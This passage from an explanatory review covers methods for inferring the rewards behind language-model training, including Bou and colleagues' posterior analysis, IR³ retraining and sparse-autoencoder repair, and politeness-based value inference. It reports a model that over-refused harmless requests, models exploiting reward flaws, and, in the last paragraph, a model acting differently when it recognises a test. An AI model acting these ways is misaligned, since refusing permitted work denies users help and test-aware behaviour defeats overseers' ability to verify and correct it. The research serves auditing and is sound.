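| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70M and 410M | Toxic or non-toxic labels on single sentences | 84.2% and 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | Llama, 1B and 8B | Which reply in a pair came from the trained model | 75.2% and 77.3% |
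| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | Llama, 1B and 8B | The same | 72.5% and 72.9% |
| *IR³* | Llama 2, 7B | Rank order under five known training rewards | Correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 |

Bou and colleagues update the posterior in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last. They measure the posterior's width by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell from −196 with a single round to −897 with five. The 1B model's representation has 2,048 coordinates, so this amounts to about 29% less variance per coordinate on average. They describe the fall as a dramatic reduction in non-identifiability, but Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so the improvement must come from having more data or from the approximation they use.

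The width does seem to matter in practice. Accuracy was almost the same with one round (76.0%) as with five (75.2%), but training new models on the rewards produced very different results. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the original reward. Predicting held-back pairs had not revealed this difference, because neither model in those pairs wrote such fragments.

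The posterior can also help identify inputs on which the reward is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the reward distinguished the altered prompts from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is less impressive, because the variance of a linear reward with independent weights grows with distance from the average text almost by construction. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of a task, but the posterior's width reflects neither problem.

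### Retraining and repair

*IR³* offers the most direct comparison with known training rewards, using five of them. The correlation averaged 0.865, and the 0.89 given in the abstract is the best of the five. For the highest-scoring tenth of replies, the true and recovered rankings overlapped by 91% on average. These replies matter most to an auditor because a model that exploits flaws in its reward will produce high-scoring ones. The researchers say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

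They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 judged the replies and preferred the new model's to those of the original trained model 48% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In a comparison of methods, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model without fitting a separate reward, did slightly better, at 49.6% against 48.1%. Successful retraining therefore shows that the recovered reward contains the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, but direct preference optimisation passes the same test without producing a separate reward to interpret.

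The researchers also tried to repair the models, which is a stricter test of the interpretation. They split the recovered reward into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into parts that people can often name. They then flagged the features that were unusually active on known examples of bad behaviour. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, the 19 flagged features corresponded to refusal phrases, hedging and mentions of safety. Penalising such features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

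Penalising the flagged features reduced the excessive refusals, which suggests that the two were related. But this doesn't show that the original model was optimising for those features, because a penalty on refusal phrases would probably reduce refusals in any model. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is of limited use for finding unsuspected problems.

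### Models whose training reward is secret

Outsiders can see only the outputs of commercial models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* uses a theory of human politeness to interpret them. For example, a speaker has to comment on a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five, and chooses among eight remarks, such as calling it "not amazing". The theory assumes that the speaker weighs giving accurate information, making the friend feel good, and appearing to care about both. The researchers used the answers of models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to infer how much weight each model gives these goals.

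On held-out answers, the mean squared error was 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with random ones, which are easy to beat. When the researchers told the models to be informative or to be kind, the weights moved in the expected direction, and further than they had in people given the same goals. This is evidence that the weights reflect something about the models' priorities, but it is weaker than the evidence from the Mexican test, because the researchers fitted new weights after changing the instructions instead of predicting the new answers beforehand.

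All these studies also assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual identifiability results no longer apply when a model can recognise a test and the observer has only a finite number of interactions. In the two rooms, an expert might go right 62.2% of the time while someone is recording and always go left otherwise. Its recorded presses would fit the room reward perfectly, however many were recorded.
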